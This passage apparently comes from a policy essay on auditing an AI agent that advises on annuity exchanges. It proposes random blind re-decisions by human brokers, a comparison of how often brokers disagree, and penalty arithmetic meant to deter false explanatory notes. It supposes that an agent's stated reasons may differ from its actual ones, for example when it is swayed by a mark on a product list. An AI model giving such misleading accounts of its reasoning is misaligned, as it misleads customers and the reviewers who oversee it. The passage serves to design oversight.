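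### Random second decisions and penalties

A firm can test the judgment-based part by having a person decide some cases again. It might pick 5% of annuity cases at random after the agent has finished, and give a broker the customer's file without the agent's recommendation or note. The broker then has to decide from the facts, whereas reviewers who see a convincing explanation tend to accept it. The selection must be random so nobody can prepare certain files more carefully.

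Two competent brokers will sometimes disagree, so the firm should give some of the same files to a second broker. If the brokers disagree with each other in 15% of cases and with the agent in 17%, the agent is about as consistent with them as they are with each other. If they disagree with the agent in 40%, the firm should investigate. At an hour per case, the first broker would need 100 hours a year to decide a 5% sample of 2,000 exchanges. The comparison tests whether the agent's advice is sound, but it can't show whether the agent's stated reasons are its actual reasons.

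Penalties can make firms take these tests seriously. Suppose a false note lets a firm earn the $14,400 commission in the specimen, and reviewers detect one false note in 50. The penalty would have to exceed $720,000 per detected note to deter a firm that cared only about money. If random checks raised the detection rate to one in five, a penalty just above $72,000 would be enough.

The broker who signs can fairly be held responsible for facts they could have checked, such as whether the customer asked for a guaranteed income. But the broker has no practical way of knowing whether a mark on a product list influenced the agent's decision, and punishing brokers for missing such an influence would encourage them to sign only vague notes. The firm is better placed to answer for the stated reasons, because it chooses the agent and can rerun its decisions. But if firms are penalized only when they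 discover a false reason, their safest course is not to test for one, so a regulator would have to make testing compulsory.
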